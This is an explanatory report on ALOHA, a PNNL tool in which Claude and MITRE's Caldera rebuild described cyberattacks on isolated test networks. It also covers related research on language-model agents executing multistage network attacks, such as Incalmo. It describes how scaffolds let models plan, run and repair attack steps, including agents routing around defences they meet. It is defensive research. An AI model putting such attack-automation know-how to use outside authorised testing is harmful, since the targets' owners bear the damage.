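# ALOHA, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tool that reconstructs cyberattacks with generative AI

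## What PNNL announced and the background needed to follow it

ALOHA is a cybersecurity tool that turns a written description of a cyberattack into a working copy of that attack. Defenders can run the copy against a test system to see whether their protections stop it. The name stands for Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research laboratory in Washington state, announced the tool on 8 January 2026 in a news release, *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). ALOHA runs on Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, and works with Caldera, open-source software from the not-for-profit organisation MITRE for rehearsing attacks on test machines. PNNL's main claim is that ALOHA took three hours to rebuild an attack of more than 100 steps on a model water treatment plant, whereas programmers working by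 hand can need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars to rebuild a sophisticated attack. PNNL also claims that the tool automates almost the whole job and writes its own fixes when a step fails.

### The laboratory, the team and the money

PNNL is a US Department of Energy laboratory run by the research organisation Battelle. It was founded in 1965 and lists chemistry, Earth sciences, biology and data science as its strengths. It also helps manage the Control Environment Laboratory Resource (CELR), a set of model industrial plants that the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps for security tests. The water treatment plant is one of these models, so the team had a realistic target in-house.

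Loc Truong, a data scientist, led the work with Kristopher Willis, a cybersecurity researcher who has competed in the finals of the hacking contest at DEF CON, the largest hacker conference in the world. The release also credits Dalton Arford, Tim Doster, Phillip Huang, Henry Kvinge, Jeff Morrow and Tim Stavenger. Some of them come from outside security. In PNNL's list of publications from the programme that funded ALOHA, Kvinge's papers are mostly about AI for mathematics and Doster's are mostly about computer vision.

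That programme is PNNL's internal Generative AI for Science, Energy, and Security investment. On its page *Generative AI*, PNNL says the programme aims to advance science, energy and security research with AI that generates text, images or software code. Nathan Hodas leads the investment, and PNNL names Tom Grimes as head of the programme's applied branch, which includes ALOHA and projects on power grids, proteins and climate models. The money probably came from the funds that national laboratories may spend on research they choose themselves, since the programme's contact address contains LDRD, the usual abbreviation for those funds. The release gives no amount.

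PNNL lists the project under the formal title "Harnessing Large Language Models for Assistive Cyber Red Teaming". Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The word "assistive" suggests a tool that helps human experts, a more modest idea than the "click and go" in Truong's comments in the January release.

PNNL has also tried to automate this work in a separate project under Arnab Bhattacharya. Its researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to generate plausible attack sequences against systems that combine computers with physical machinery. The motivation was much the same as ALOHA's. Skilled teams draft attack sequences by hand, which is slow and expensive, and there are too few people to do it. Bhattacharya's approach searches for attacks that could happen, whereas ALOHA starts from someone's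 description of a particular attack.

Anthropic supplied access to Claude and, according to PNNL, gets rigorous testing of its technology in return, with the aim of preventing misuse. Anthropic's article on the project, *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, says PNNL contributed the expertise and the physical test plant, and argues that neither side could have run the experiment alone. Marina Favaro, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, said in PNNL's release that the results feed into the company's safety processes and into how it builds Claude. Neither account mentions payment.

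Such partnerships had become common by then. Anthropic had already worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear risks from AI, and Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* describes a similar collaboration between OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

### From first funding to announcement

Truong received funding in late 2024 and had an early prototype in early 2025, according to IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries*, the only published source for those dates. The first public traces of the work are in PNNL's publication list, which has a 19 May 2025 poster on language-model agents for red teaming and a 23 July online item by Huang and Truong on automatically evaluating such agents.

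On 4 August 2025, Truong presented the work at a closed online summit of the Department of Homeland Security. Three weeks later, PNNL's *Summit Showcases Partnerships, Tech for Homeland Security* (2025) described it as a framework that would work as a "co-pilot" with cyber experts and set up an attack simulation in minutes. PNNL was therefore claiming a setup time of minutes at least four months before the January release. The basis for that claim is unclear. Anthropic dates the water plant test only to summer 2025, so it may have come before or after Truong's talk, and the figure from that test is three hours.

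The test took place about half a year before the announcement and used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic says in its article is no longer one of its most advanced models. The results therefore show what a mid-2025 model could do inside PNNL's software. A newer model would probably do better, and Anthropic expects such improvements to help attackers as well as defenders.

### The terms behind the announcement

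An invented attack on a town library's computers illustrates most of the vocabulary. A stranger reads the front-desk password off a sticky note, logs in with it over lunch, looks through the list of shared folders and copies the staff holiday calendar.

The page that the librarian writes about this afterwards is an attack report: a written account of how an intrusion was carried out, from which defenders work. Real ones run much longer. Idaho National Laboratory, another Department of Energy laboratory, published INL's *Precusor Analysis Report* (2022) on the 2019 attack with the LockerGoga ransomware on the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro. (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment.)

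Attackers' own documents can serve the same purpose. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Willis gave the example of the Conti ransomware group's playbook, 30 to 40 pages of instructions leaked a few years ago. Willis noted that its English translation describes some attacks wrongly and that the text contains incorrect commands. A tool that works from such documents has to handle these errors.

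The stranger's four actions form an attack chain, the sequence of steps from first entry to the attacker's goal. Each step depends on earlier ones. If the librarian had changed the password that morning, the stranger would never have seen the folders. Defenders therefore want to know the whole sequence, so that they may be able to break it early. PNNL says a complex chain might have 20 tactics and 100 steps, but it does not define how it counts either.

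Security specialists describe such steps at three levels of detail, called tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. The tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at that stage, in this case getting into the network. The technique is the general means, in this case using a genuine account. The procedure is the exact way the attacker does it, in this case typing the password from the sticky note into the front-desk computer while the staff are at lunch. A rebuilt attack needs all three, and the procedure takes the most work to supply because it depends on the particular machines and accounts.

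ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. It gives defenders a common vocabulary, so two analysts who would describe the library login in different words can both file it under the technique "Valid Accounts" and the tactic "Initial Access". *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in cybersecurity, treats ATT&CK as an established framework alongside the Cyber Kill Chain, another scheme that divides an attack into stages. An ATT&CK entry describes a technique in general terms, so somebody still has to turn it into operations that run on a given network.

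Willis told IT Brew that nobody in the industry shares TTPs because working them out costs so much. Willis presumably means the working procedures, since ATT&CK is a free public list of tactics and techniques. PNNL likewise says in its release that a company that has paid to reconstruct an attack has little incentive to share the details with others who might face it. According to Truong, a defender usually receives a text document, and someone then has to rebuild the attack from it.

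A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. Given the words "The library closes at", it will continue with a likely time of day. It can also produce computer code and commands, since these are text too. The model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. "Library" might be one token, and a rarer word such as "librarianship" might be two or three.

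PNNL reports that ALOHA generated 1 million tokens in one test on a multi-step attack chain. That would be about 750,000 words at the usual estimate of three quarters of an English word per token, although the ratio differs for code. The token count doesn't show how much of the output was correct, because a model that often failed and tried again would also generate many tokens.

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software, called a scaffold, carries out the actions it writes and feeds back the results so that it can write the next action based on them. ALOHA is a scaffold that PNNL built around Claude. Truong demonstrated this process for IT Brew with a harmless task, asking ALOHA in plain English for the network address of a test computer. The first method did not work on that machine, so ALOHA tried another that used the computer's name and obtained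 the address.

An ordinary script would have stopped at the first failure unless its author had foreseen the problem and included the second method. The survey *LLM agents security duality* draws this contrast more generally, between older security automation, which follows a fixed workflow that people must update by hand, and agents, which revise their actions as results come in. This could save a defender rebuilding a 100-step attack a lot of tedious repair, but it also means the agent may take a route that nobody specified beforehand.

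### What is on the public record

The published evidence on ALOHA consists of PNNL's news release, Anthropic's article of well under a thousand words, and press coverage based largely on those two texts and on interviews with Truong and Willis. PNNL's publication list for the programme adds four entries on this line of work: the poster, the summit talk, the July 2025 item on evaluation, and an online item from 22 January 2026 under the tool's name. The list contains no journal article or technical report on ALOHA. Two of the four entries are listed under "Conference Proceedings", but they give only a date and the word "Online" where a published paper would have a volume or an identifier.

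Other groups working on the same problem have published research papers about their systems. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes a system that also uses language models to turn written information about attackers into a running attack. Readers would expect a similar paper on ALOHA to state how many times the team ran each test, how often the tool failed, when the clock started and what counted as a finished reconstruction. The release and Anthropic's article give none of these details. Anthropic mentions "one of the runs" of the water plant test, so there was more than one, and it credits PNNL with the estimate that ALOHA cut the work from weeks to three hours. The July 2025 item suggests that the team can score its agents automatically, but neither the release nor Anthropic's article includes any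 scores.

The two main sources also have an interest in the outcome. PNNL developed the tool, and its researchers told SIGNAL Media that they were talking to people in government and industry about commercialising it. Anthropic sells the model it runs on. Their accounts are not independent either, because Anthropic thanks Truong and Willis for sharing the data behind its article. The figures are therefore best treated as a developer's report on its own product, although this is no reason to think they are wrong, and a national laboratory would have a lot to lose by inventing them.

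The press coverage adds useful detail but little independent evidence. Axios explains what happens at each stage more clearly than PNNL does, and SIGNAL Media has Willis's account of the Conti playbook. Only IT Brew describes a live demonstration, and the one task it reports in detail is the search for a network address. Its reporter also asked an outsider, Justin Turner, a director in the security and privacy practice of the consulting firm Protiviti, for an opinion. Turner thought a platform of this type could let organisations with small teams test their own defences more often and more realistically. The article does not report that Turner had tried ALOHA.

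## What it means to reconstruct a cyberattack

Reconstructing a cyberattack can mean working out what happened from the traces the attacker left, as an investigator does, or carrying out the attack again, as a tester does. ALOHA reconstructs attacks in the second sense. PNNL's release makes the two easy to confuse because it justifies reconstruction by saying that defenders need to understand exactly how an attack occurred, which is the investigator's job.

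### Working out what happened

Forensic reconstruction means using logs and other traces to work out what happened in an intrusion, without running it again. *SoK* (2020), a survey of AI in digital forensics, describes it as reasoning from the state of digital objects back to the events that caused that state. Investigators usually want to know the order of events too. *Intelligent Forensics in Next-Generation Mobile Networks*, a 2026 survey, uses the term "timeline reconstruction" for turning mixed traces into a time-ordered account.

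The log on the library's front-desk computer might show a login at 12:40, when the staff were at lunch, and the file server's log might show someone copying the holiday calendar six minutes later. Together, the logs would show most of the attack chain, if both clocks were right. Neither would record that the stranger read the password on a sticky note, so the librarian would have to guess how the stranger got it.

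Language models can do some of the work of reconstructing an attack. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about an incident from its logs. Prewritten searches first pull suspicious activity out of the logs and condense it into summaries. The system then gives the summaries most relevant to each question to a language model, which writes an answer and includes the evidence for it.

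In the main test, models had to identify the infected machine, its name, the user whose account was on it, the websites that had delivered the infection and the outside servers the machine had then contacted. The team used four publicly available malware incidents with between 774 and 5,701 log entries each. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in ALOHA's water plant test, and DeepSeek V3 found every item in the reference answers for all four incidents. The other six models averaged between 75% and 95%. Claude did much worse without the searches. When the team gave it raw logs from one incident, only 158 of 3,694 entries fitted into its input, and it identified the victim but none of the attacker's websites or servers.

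A separate test came closer to reconstructing a whole attack. The system had to use logs from a private exercise on a Windows network to list what the attacker had done in each of three short periods. With Llama 3.1, run on the team's own hardware, it found 22 of the 26 steps that people had identified by reading the logs, and it reported no false ones. But the test covered only one exercise, and the team had developed its searches for the kinds of attack in the tests, so the system would probably miss more steps in an unfamiliar attack.

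Cadet and colleagues' system produces a written account of an attack, which is roughly what ALOHA needs as input. A defender could use the two kinds of tool in sequence, but the four steps missing from the account would also be missing from ALOHA's reconstruction unless someone noticed the gap.

The boundary between forensics and defence testing is not perfectly sharp, because investigators sometimes use test machines too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion detection research handles time, includes ViSe, a 2006 system that reconstructed the order of events in a virtual testbed. The purpose is a better guide than the equipment, so someone who runs an attack to find out what happened last month is doing forensics, even if the run looks just like a defence test.

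### Carrying out the attack again

Adversary emulation tests defences by reproducing the known behaviour of a particular attacker or attack in a controlled setting. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines it as assessing security by applying intelligence about specific adversaries and how they operate. Anthropic explicitly counts copying a single attack as adversary emulation, the case that matters most for ALOHA.

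ALOHA fits this definition because it starts from a finished description of an attack and re-implements that attack. PNNL describes no stage at which ALOHA examines the victim's logs. Someone has to complete the investigation first, and PNNL's figures don't include the hours or weeks that takes.

Testers rerun an attack to compare results. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a 2026 review, argues that a written emulation plan makes an attack exercise a repeatable measurement, because testers can run the same plan against different configurations and score each one. *COHORT* (2026) describes a research system that applies this idea by using Caldera to replay an observed attack after changing the network's defences. The system deliberately excludes attackers who change their plans in response. If the attacker and the defences both changed, testers couldn't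 tell which change had affected the result.

Three other kinds of security test resemble adversary emulation, and people often use the names loosely. The table shows what each would involve at the library.

| Activity | Starts from | Question at the library |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | A system that may have weaknesses | Can someone get at the staff files by any route? |
| Red teaming, in the narrow sense | A goal | Could an outsider take the calendar without anyone noticing? |
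| Adversary emulation | Knowledge of a particular attacker or attack | Would the library stop the sticky-note attack if someone tried it again? |
| Breach-and-attack simulation | A ready-made collection of attack scenarios | Which of these scenarios do the library's protections stop? |

A penetration tester looks for ways around security features, according to a glossary from the University at Albany (2019). The tester can use any weakness, whether or not a real attacker has ever exploited it. Someone emulating an attack has to follow the original attacker's steps, even when an easier way in is available.

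Red teaming is harder to define. Strom and colleagues define it as taking an attacker's view and trying to reach a goal undetected, without using known threat intelligence, which makes it an alternative to emulation. But *Getting Started with ATT&CK* (2019), another MITRE publication, by Strom, Schulz and Nickels, calls adversary emulation a type of red team engagement. The official US definition, in NIST's glossary entry for *red team*, is also broad enough to include emulation. PNNL follows the broad usage, since its formal project title for ALOHA refers to red teaming and its release refers to adversary emulation.

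Breach-and-attack simulation tools are mainly commercial products. Companies such as SafeBreach and AttackIQ sell platforms that run attack scenarios automatically and, according to *HAVE* (2026), report a pass or fail for each. Simulation differs from emulation in emphasis, and a platform can do both. In its documentation, MITRE describes Caldera as an adversary emulation platform for running breach-and-attack simulation exercises.

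### Three hard cases

ALOHA would presumably process a description of an imaginary attack in the same way as a description of a real one, since the two look much alike. *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* (Damodaran and Rowe, 2025) distinguishes emulating a potential adversary from emulating a documented one, and classifies the former as automated penetration testing. Such testing can be useful, but it isn't reconstruction, because there is no original attack against which to check the copy's accuracy.

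A copy of an attack may also reach the attacker's goal by a different technique. ALOHA has done something like this. Truong told SIGNAL Media about a run in which a network fault stopped ALOHA from downloading a file the team had prepared for one step, and the tool found a way to reach the objective without it. In the run that Anthropic describes, Claude used another known way of getting past a Windows permission check after the first one failed.

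Practitioners accept some freedom of this kind. In *Adversary Emulation Plans*, MITRE asks operators to keep to an adversary's known behaviour but lets them choose how to implement it. Damodaran and Rowe are stricter and want automation to reproduce the actions, their order and the conditions on the system as closely as possible. How much a substitution matters depends on the defence under test. Strom and colleagues note that an attacker can read a computer's network settings with more than one Windows command, so a detector that watches for one of them may miss another. A reconstruction that swaps commands could therefore test the wrong thing even if it matches the right ATT&CK technique. If it replaces most of the attacker's steps, it is a penetration test with the same goal as the original attack.

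The third difficulty is a report that leaves out the first break-in, as the library's logs did. Testers can start from a machine or account that they treat as already compromised, which *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, a 2025 paper, calls an "assumed breach" simulation. The rest of the attack is still a legitimate emulation, but it can't show whether the defences would have kept the attacker out. Testers can also fill the gap with a plausible break-in. MITRE did something similar for its own plans. Few public reports explain how attackers connect their techniques, so its team supplied a sample sequence from general red-teaming experience. Such a sequence is informed guesswork, and whoever reads the test results needs to know which steps came from the report.

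### How people do it by hand

Strom, Schulz and Nickels set out five stages for reproducing an attacker's behaviour in *Getting Started with ATT&CK*. A team gathers what it knows about an attacker that threatens its organisation, matches the attacker's behaviour to ATT&CK techniques and arranges the techniques into a sequence. It then finds or writes tools to reproduce each technique, and runs the attack while working closely with the defenders so that both sides learn what the defenders missed and why.

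Much of the difficulty lies in making the steps work together. A step often needs the output of the previous one. It can also depend on the state of the machine or on outside conditions, and Damodaran and Rowe give the examples of a particular hour of the day and a temperature reading from a sensor. Conditions may have changed by the time a step runs, perhaps because a defender has undone the attacker's work. A faithful copy may even need long pauses, since real attacks can last weeks or months.

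Damodaran and Rowe, who work at MITRE, published an unusually detailed account of how much work this takes. Their example is an emulation that MITRE used to evaluate security companies' products. It imitated Wizard Spider, the Russia-based criminal group behind the Conti ransomware. Three people spent two months reviewing the intelligence, five spent three months developing the individual attack actions, and three spent five months coding the scenario. Ten people then spent two months running it, including training and trial runs. With the detection criteria, the analysis and the final report, the tasks add up to 17 months.

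This is far more than the weeks PNNL says it usually takes to rebuild a sophisticated attack, but the two figures describe different jobs. MITRE had to produce a public test that was fair to competing companies, and only the first three tasks, which took ten months in total, resemble what ALOHA does.

The same account helps explain why language models are attractive for reconstructing attacks. Damodaran and Rowe were promoting EL, a visual programming language in which a team draws an attack plan that a computer can run. EL cut the time for repeating an existing emulation by 58%, from 7 months to about 3. For a first emulation it saved only 7%, because coding the scenario in EL took two months longer than coding it conventionally. EL made an attack much faster to repeat, but someone still had to understand and build it first, which is the stage ALOHA is aimed at.

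### What Caldera automates

Caldera has a central server that sends instructions to small programs installed on the test machines. The programs carry out the instructions and report back. MITRE calls these programs agents, although they contain no language model and do no planning.

MITRE explains in *Learning the terminology*, from an older version of the documentation, that Caldera stores each attack action as an "ability" and defines an "adversary" as a collection of abilities. A component called the planner chooses the next ability based on the information gathered so far. For the library attack, one ability might list the shared folders and another might copy a file. The copying ability needs a folder name, so it can run only after the listing ability finds one.

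A user can assemble an attack from a library of more than 1,700 ready-made actions and let Caldera run it. But somebody still has to decide which actions match the attack report and write any that are missing. According to PNNL, people also enter many of the parameters by hand, particularly if the attacker tailored the attack to one system, and they usually have to fix new errors that appear on repeated runs.

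*Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025) reviews the limits of Caldera and similar tools and concludes that adversary emulation remains a mostly manual task. Caldera assumes the attacker is already inside, so it leaves out the break-in. Repeated runs generally produce the same sequence of actions, which helps defenders compare two configurations but makes training exercises predictable. Users also can't easily make the simulated attacker stealthier or clumsier. And Caldera sometimes runs a step without the higher privileges that the attacker gained in the step before.

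Their own system, Bounty Hunter, is an addition to Caldera that tackles these problems without a language model. The user names a goal, and the system looks for a chain of actions leading to it. Each action has one list of facts that must be known before it can run and another of facts it reveals. Bounty Hunter gives the goal a value of 1,000 and every other action a value of 1, then multiplies future values by 0.4 for each step away. An action one step before the goal is worth 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401, and an action two steps before it is worth 1 + 0.4 × 401, or about 161. Bounty Hunter runs the most valuable action that is currently possible, which brings it closer to the goal.

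In the main experiment, Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues gave it a range of network addresses and the goal of taking over a small Windows network with two workstations and a server. It got in, recovered when one action failed and reached the goal in about 12.5 minutes on an ordinary laptop. With its random option switched on, it produced 999 different sequences in 1,000 simulated repetitions.

The experiment still required considerable preparation. The team had written 22 extra actions based on a campaign by the hacking group APT29, including those needed for the goal. People have to describe each new action and its conditions before a planner of this kind can use it. The test network had deliberately weak settings, with Microsoft's antivirus software off. Antivirus software recognises and blocks Caldera's standard programs, so testers have to disable it or make exceptions, which makes the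 test less realistic. The team also replaced the original campaign's phishing email with password guessing, so the emulation differed from its source at the first step.

Bounty Hunter has to find its own route to a goal, whereas ALOHA's input already contains one. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues say language models struggle to plan long attacks and sometimes invent facts. They based this criticism on earlier systems such as PentestGPT, from 2024, and it quickly became dated as models improved. Their point about conditions has held up better, because any tool that rebuilds an attack, with or without a language model, has to work out what each step needs to succeed.

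### The Conti playbook

Willis's example for SIGNAL Media shows how hard it can be to get those steps out of a document. The Conti group ran its ransomware as a business, with affiliates breaking into victims' networks for a share of the profits. In 2021 one affiliate, apparently unhappy about the pay, leaked a 113 MB archive of tools and training material. ITPro's *Resentful hacker exposes Conti ransomware gang's tools* reports that a security researcher confirmed it was genuine. The archive included the playbook, a training manual for affiliates, some of them beginners. Cisco Talos, the security research group that translated the playbook into English, judged it detailed enough for an inexperienced criminal to compromise a large company.

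Willis said that a person working through the playbook needed 20 to 30 days to build all the tactics, techniques and procedures and make sure they worked, while ALOHA needed about an hour. The estimate covers everything in the playbook's 30 or 40 pages, which offer several ways of doing some things and don't record any single attack from start to finish. A beginner, who could supposedly follow the playbook, would need only one route that worked on the target network. The playbook's writers also drew on other manuals, two of which Cisco Talos translated as well.

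Language problems added to the work. Cisco Talos found that machine translations had garbled some passages, and that the original text had many grammatical mistakes and odd word choices, perhaps because its writers had machine-translated parts of it from English. When a command from such a text fails on a test machine, the cause could be the writer's error, a mistranslation or the machine's setup. The tester has to check these possibilities for every command that fails, which takes time.

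A careful tester would not correct every mistake, because, as Willis pointed out, the wrong commands can serve as a signature of the group. Affiliates who copy a faulty instruction will all make the same unusual error, which ordinary staff are unlikely to type by accident. A failed command can appear in a log just as a successful one can, so a defender who knows about the error can watch for it and may get a warning before the attacker finds a version that works.

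This only applies to mistakes in the original. If a translator introduced the error, affiliates reading the Russian text would not have typed it. The signature has also become weaker evidence of who is responsible, because any criminal can now follow the leaked playbook and because Conti shut down in May 2022, according to ReliaQuest. Strom and colleagues warn against identifying a group by its techniques alone.

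Attackers did not always follow Conti's manual. Cisco Talos compared it with ransomware cases its staff had investigated and found much in common, but in many of the real cases attackers had automated a step that the manual tells affiliates to do by hand. Rebuilding an attack from the manual therefore gives defenders an emulation of what Conti taught, which may differ from any attack its affiliates carried out.

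The faulty commands in the Conti playbook also pose a problem for ALOHA, because it can fix errors automatically. PNNL presents this ability as a main advantage over older tools, and for most attack reports it probably is. But correcting the Conti commands would produce a smoother attack without the mistakes that defenders could have used to recognise it. Someone would have to find the errors first so that the user could tell ALOHA which ones to keep.

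## How ALOHA turns a description into a running attack

A person describes an attack to ALOHA in ordinary English. Claude turns the description into steps, and Caldera runs them on a test network. ALOHA checks the results and tries again when something fails. The person then changes the network's defences and runs the attack again. Axios gives the fullest account of this cycle. PNNL, Anthropic and IT Brew add details, some of which are hard to reconcile.

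### From description to steps

PNNL envisions a defender entering a newly received report of an attack into ALOHA and telling the program to re-create the steps. According to Axios, the defender can also describe a hypothetical attack. The published examples range in length from the eight-word prompt in IT Brew's demonstration to the Conti playbook, which is a whole manual. Truong told IT Brew that ALOHA can simulate anything a person can describe in English, a much broader claim than these examples support.

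Claude then expands the description into a sequence detailed enough for a computer to run. Axios says the system does this from "its own knowledge base", which probably means what Claude learned in training but could mean a separate collection of documents. Either way, some of the detail comes from outside the attack report. For example, the librarian's page might describe the stranger looking through the shared folders without naming the program used, so Claude would have to choose one.

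Willis says in PNNL's release that ALOHA also adapts attacks to particular hardware, software and environments. The same report could therefore lead to different commands on two networks. This helps defenders who want to know whether an attack on another organisation would work on their own network, but it also makes the reconstruction less like the original attack.

PNNL says a person guides ALOHA but doesn't explain what guidance the person gives after entering the description. None of the accounts mentions anyone checking the steps before they run.

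### The tools PNNL prepared

Anthropic says the scaffold includes "tools" that PNNL's team defined in advance. These are pieces of code that make it easier for Claude to act on a network. A model generally uses a tool by naming it and supplying a few details, and the code then carries out the action. A tool for the library attack might list the shared folders on whichever computer Claude names. Claude wouldn't have to write the commands itself, so it would have fewer chances to get them wrong.

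The public accounts identify only one of ALOHA's tools, the Windows tool that failed during the water plant test. Before the run Truong described to SIGNAL Media, the team had also prepared at least part of the attack, a file that ALOHA then couldn't download. Truong said the team wants to give ALOHA more sophisticated tools as new models become able to use them.

### Running the steps

According to Axios, Caldera takes the steps from Claude and runs them against a test network in a contained environment. PNNL says ALOHA launches the attack against "the original target system in a siloed, offline environment". For a working company network, this presumably means a copy, because few companies could take the original offline for testing.

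The isolation matters because the actions have real effects on the machines. IT Brew reports that ALOHA's agent can upload data, install software packages and destroy assets. PNNL doesn't explain how the test network stays offline while Claude, which normally runs in a data centre, receives the results.

The three main accounts also divide the work differently.

| Task | PNNL | Anthropic | Axios |
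|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the steps | ALOHA, with human guidance | Claude, with PNNL's scaffold | Claude |
| Carrying them out | ALOHA, working with Caldera | Claude, through predefined tools | Caldera |
| Responding to a failed step | ALOHA | Claude | ALOHA |
| Changing the defences | Defenders | Not specified | The analyst |

Some of these differences are only in wording. ALOHA consists of a scaffold and a model, so PNNL may credit ALOHA with the same repair that Anthropic credits to Claude.

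The sources differ more substantially over Caldera. Anthropic's article doesn't mention Caldera and describes Claude acting through PNNL's tools. Those tools might pass their instructions to Caldera, but no source says so. Axios reports that Claude writes out the attack for Caldera to run, so an analyst could read the plan before the attack began. If Claude chooses each action after seeing the last result, there is no complete plan to read. ALOHA may do some of both, since Axios also says that it can change the next action during a run.

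### The repair loop

ALOHA monitors the attack as it runs and checks whether each step had its intended effect, according to Axios. If a step fails, ALOHA can change the next action and continue.

IT Brew's demonstration shows this loop on a very small task, finding a network address. Attackers want such addresses early to learn which machines they could attack. Truong had connected ALOHA to a test computer, Caldera and Claude Sonnet 4. Truong's prompt stated only the desired result, so ALOHA had to find a method. It found the address after a first attempt failed.

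ALOHA also kept a log of the tools it used and the commands it ran. In a longer attack, an analyst could use the log to find where the reconstruction differed from the report. PNNL hasn't published any of these logs.

A network address is easy to check, because the output either contains one or doesn't. Other steps can fail without an error message. In the library attack, for example, a command might run normally but copy the wrong file. Software would count this as a success if it looked only for error messages and didn't check for the intended effect. Axios says ALOHA checks the effect, while PNNL mentions only errors. Neither explains how the check works or how many attempts ALOHA makes before stopping.

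ALOHA seems to use the description to guide its repairs as well as its first attempt. According to SIGNAL Media, after the download failed, ALOHA's automatic retry feature used the description to keep trying until it reached the objective another way. This suggests that users who want a close copy of an attack should describe the attacker's methods as well as the goal. If the prompt gives only the goal, as it did in the demonstration, ALOHA may reach it by a method the original attacker didn't use.

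### Changing the defences and running it again

After the attack runs, the defenders strengthen the system and ALOHA attacks it again. Axios reports that analysts can change conditions, such as which security products are in place, and replay the attack until they are satisfied with the outcome.

Truong told IT Brew in an email that the latest version of ALOHA also suggests defences. Willis said that ALOHA connects to a team's existing defensive tools, and Truong said these tools can generate rules for detecting the attack. A rule for the library might raise an alarm whenever someone uses the front-desk account at lunchtime. But IT Brew gives no example of a defence that ALOHA suggested, and PNNL has not published any test of whether the suggestions work.

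It is also unclear whether ALOHA repeats the same steps on each run. If the library blocked the front-desk account from copying files, a fixed replay would fail at that point, showing that the new rule stops the original attack. An agent with a repair loop might instead treat the rule as an error and look for a way around it. This would be a useful test of the library against an attacker who adapts, but it wouldn't show whether the rule stops the original attack.

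Axios uses the word "replaying", which suggests a fixed attack. In PNNL's release, Willis describes a tool that adapts attacks and keeps attacking to find gaps, which suggests the attack may change. Ideally, an analyst could switch the repairs off for a strict comparison and on for a harder test, but PNNL doesn't say whether ALOHA allows this.

### The run that produced a million tokens

In one test, ALOHA generated a million tokens from simple plain-language guidance. PNNL calls these tokens "outputs", but a single command may contain dozens of them, so the number of attack actions would be smaller.

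The figure shows that the model produced far more text than the person had to write. It also suggests that a long attack involves a lot of work after the first prompt. PNNL doesn't say how the tokens were divided between planning, commands and repairs, how long the run took or whether the attack reached its goal. It also doesn't say how many steps the chain had, so the average number of tokens per step can't be calculated.

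More computation tends to help with attacks of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, for *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The models attempted a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, under different limits on computation. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computation, so each tenfold increase brought roughly the same improvement, and the institute saw no sign of this levelling off.

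A large token count is therefore not evidence that something went wrong. But the institute could draw its conclusion only because it measured both performance and computation, whereas PNNL reports only the amount of text.

### Why the scaffold matters

An earlier research system, Incalmo, shows how much the software around a model can contribute. Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*. Most of the team worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and one member worked at Anthropic. In most of the networks, the goal was to steal all the important data. Two of the networks were modeled on real incidents, the Equifax data breach and the attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline.

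The team first let three models write their own commands, with five attempts at each network. None completed an attack. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got the best result, taking one file out of 25 from one network in one of its attempts. The models often tried things that could never have worked, such as exploiting a flaw that the network didn't have. They also chose sensible actions but got the details of the command wrong.

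Incalmo is a layer of software between the model and the network. It offers the model five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and turns the model's choice into working commands. It also records what the attacker has learned and can list possible routes to a target.

With the Incalmo layer, the models fully achieved the goal in five of the ten networks and partly achieved it in four more. In the Equifax simulation, all six models tested with Incalmo took some of the data, and four took all of it. Without Incalmo, the same four had completed only 0.8% of the stages in that attack.

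These are the best results from five attempts, and a network counts as a success if any of the six models succeeded there. Singer and colleagues chose this measure because a real attacker can keep trying. A defender who wants to reproduce an attack quickly would care more about how often a single attempt works.

The layer mattered more than the size of the model. Smaller models with Incalmo fully succeeded in five networks, while larger models without it fully succeeded in none. But when the team replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrower actions, no model achieved even part of a goal in any network. In one network, Claude Sonnet 3.5 did worse with these actions than when it wrote its own commands. The benefit seems to have depended on how much work each tool did for the model, and Anthropic's brief description of ALOHA's tools doesn't say how much they do.

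A later version of the study tested whether a model could carry out the tasks as well as plan them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed in all three networks when it did everything. When it took over only one kind of task and conventional code did the others, it could succeed in all three, depending on which kind it took over. The team saw similar results with Claude Sonnet 4, which ALOHA used in IT Brew's demonstration and the water plant test. Sonnet 4 therefore probably needed substantial help from PNNL's software on a long attack.

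Like ALOHA, Incalmo uses Caldera and puts software between a language model and a network. The Incalmo team found that none of Caldera's built-in commands supported its five tasks, so it had to write the connecting code itself. No source says that ALOHA contains any of Incalmo's code. Incalmo's models received a goal and had to work out how to reach it, while ALOHA receives a description of an attack that has often already worked somewhere. ALOHA's task should be easier in that respect, although it also has to stay close to the original attack.

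The Incalmo results also come from favourable conditions. Anthropic notes in its summary that the networks had no active defences, the attacks used only known flaws, and the team had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. ALOHA may also have been tailored to its test, since PNNL's team had prepared a file for the attack Truong described. A scaffold that works well in one test may need new tools for another. Truong said in PNNL's release that an important next step is for people to try ALOHA on different types of systems.

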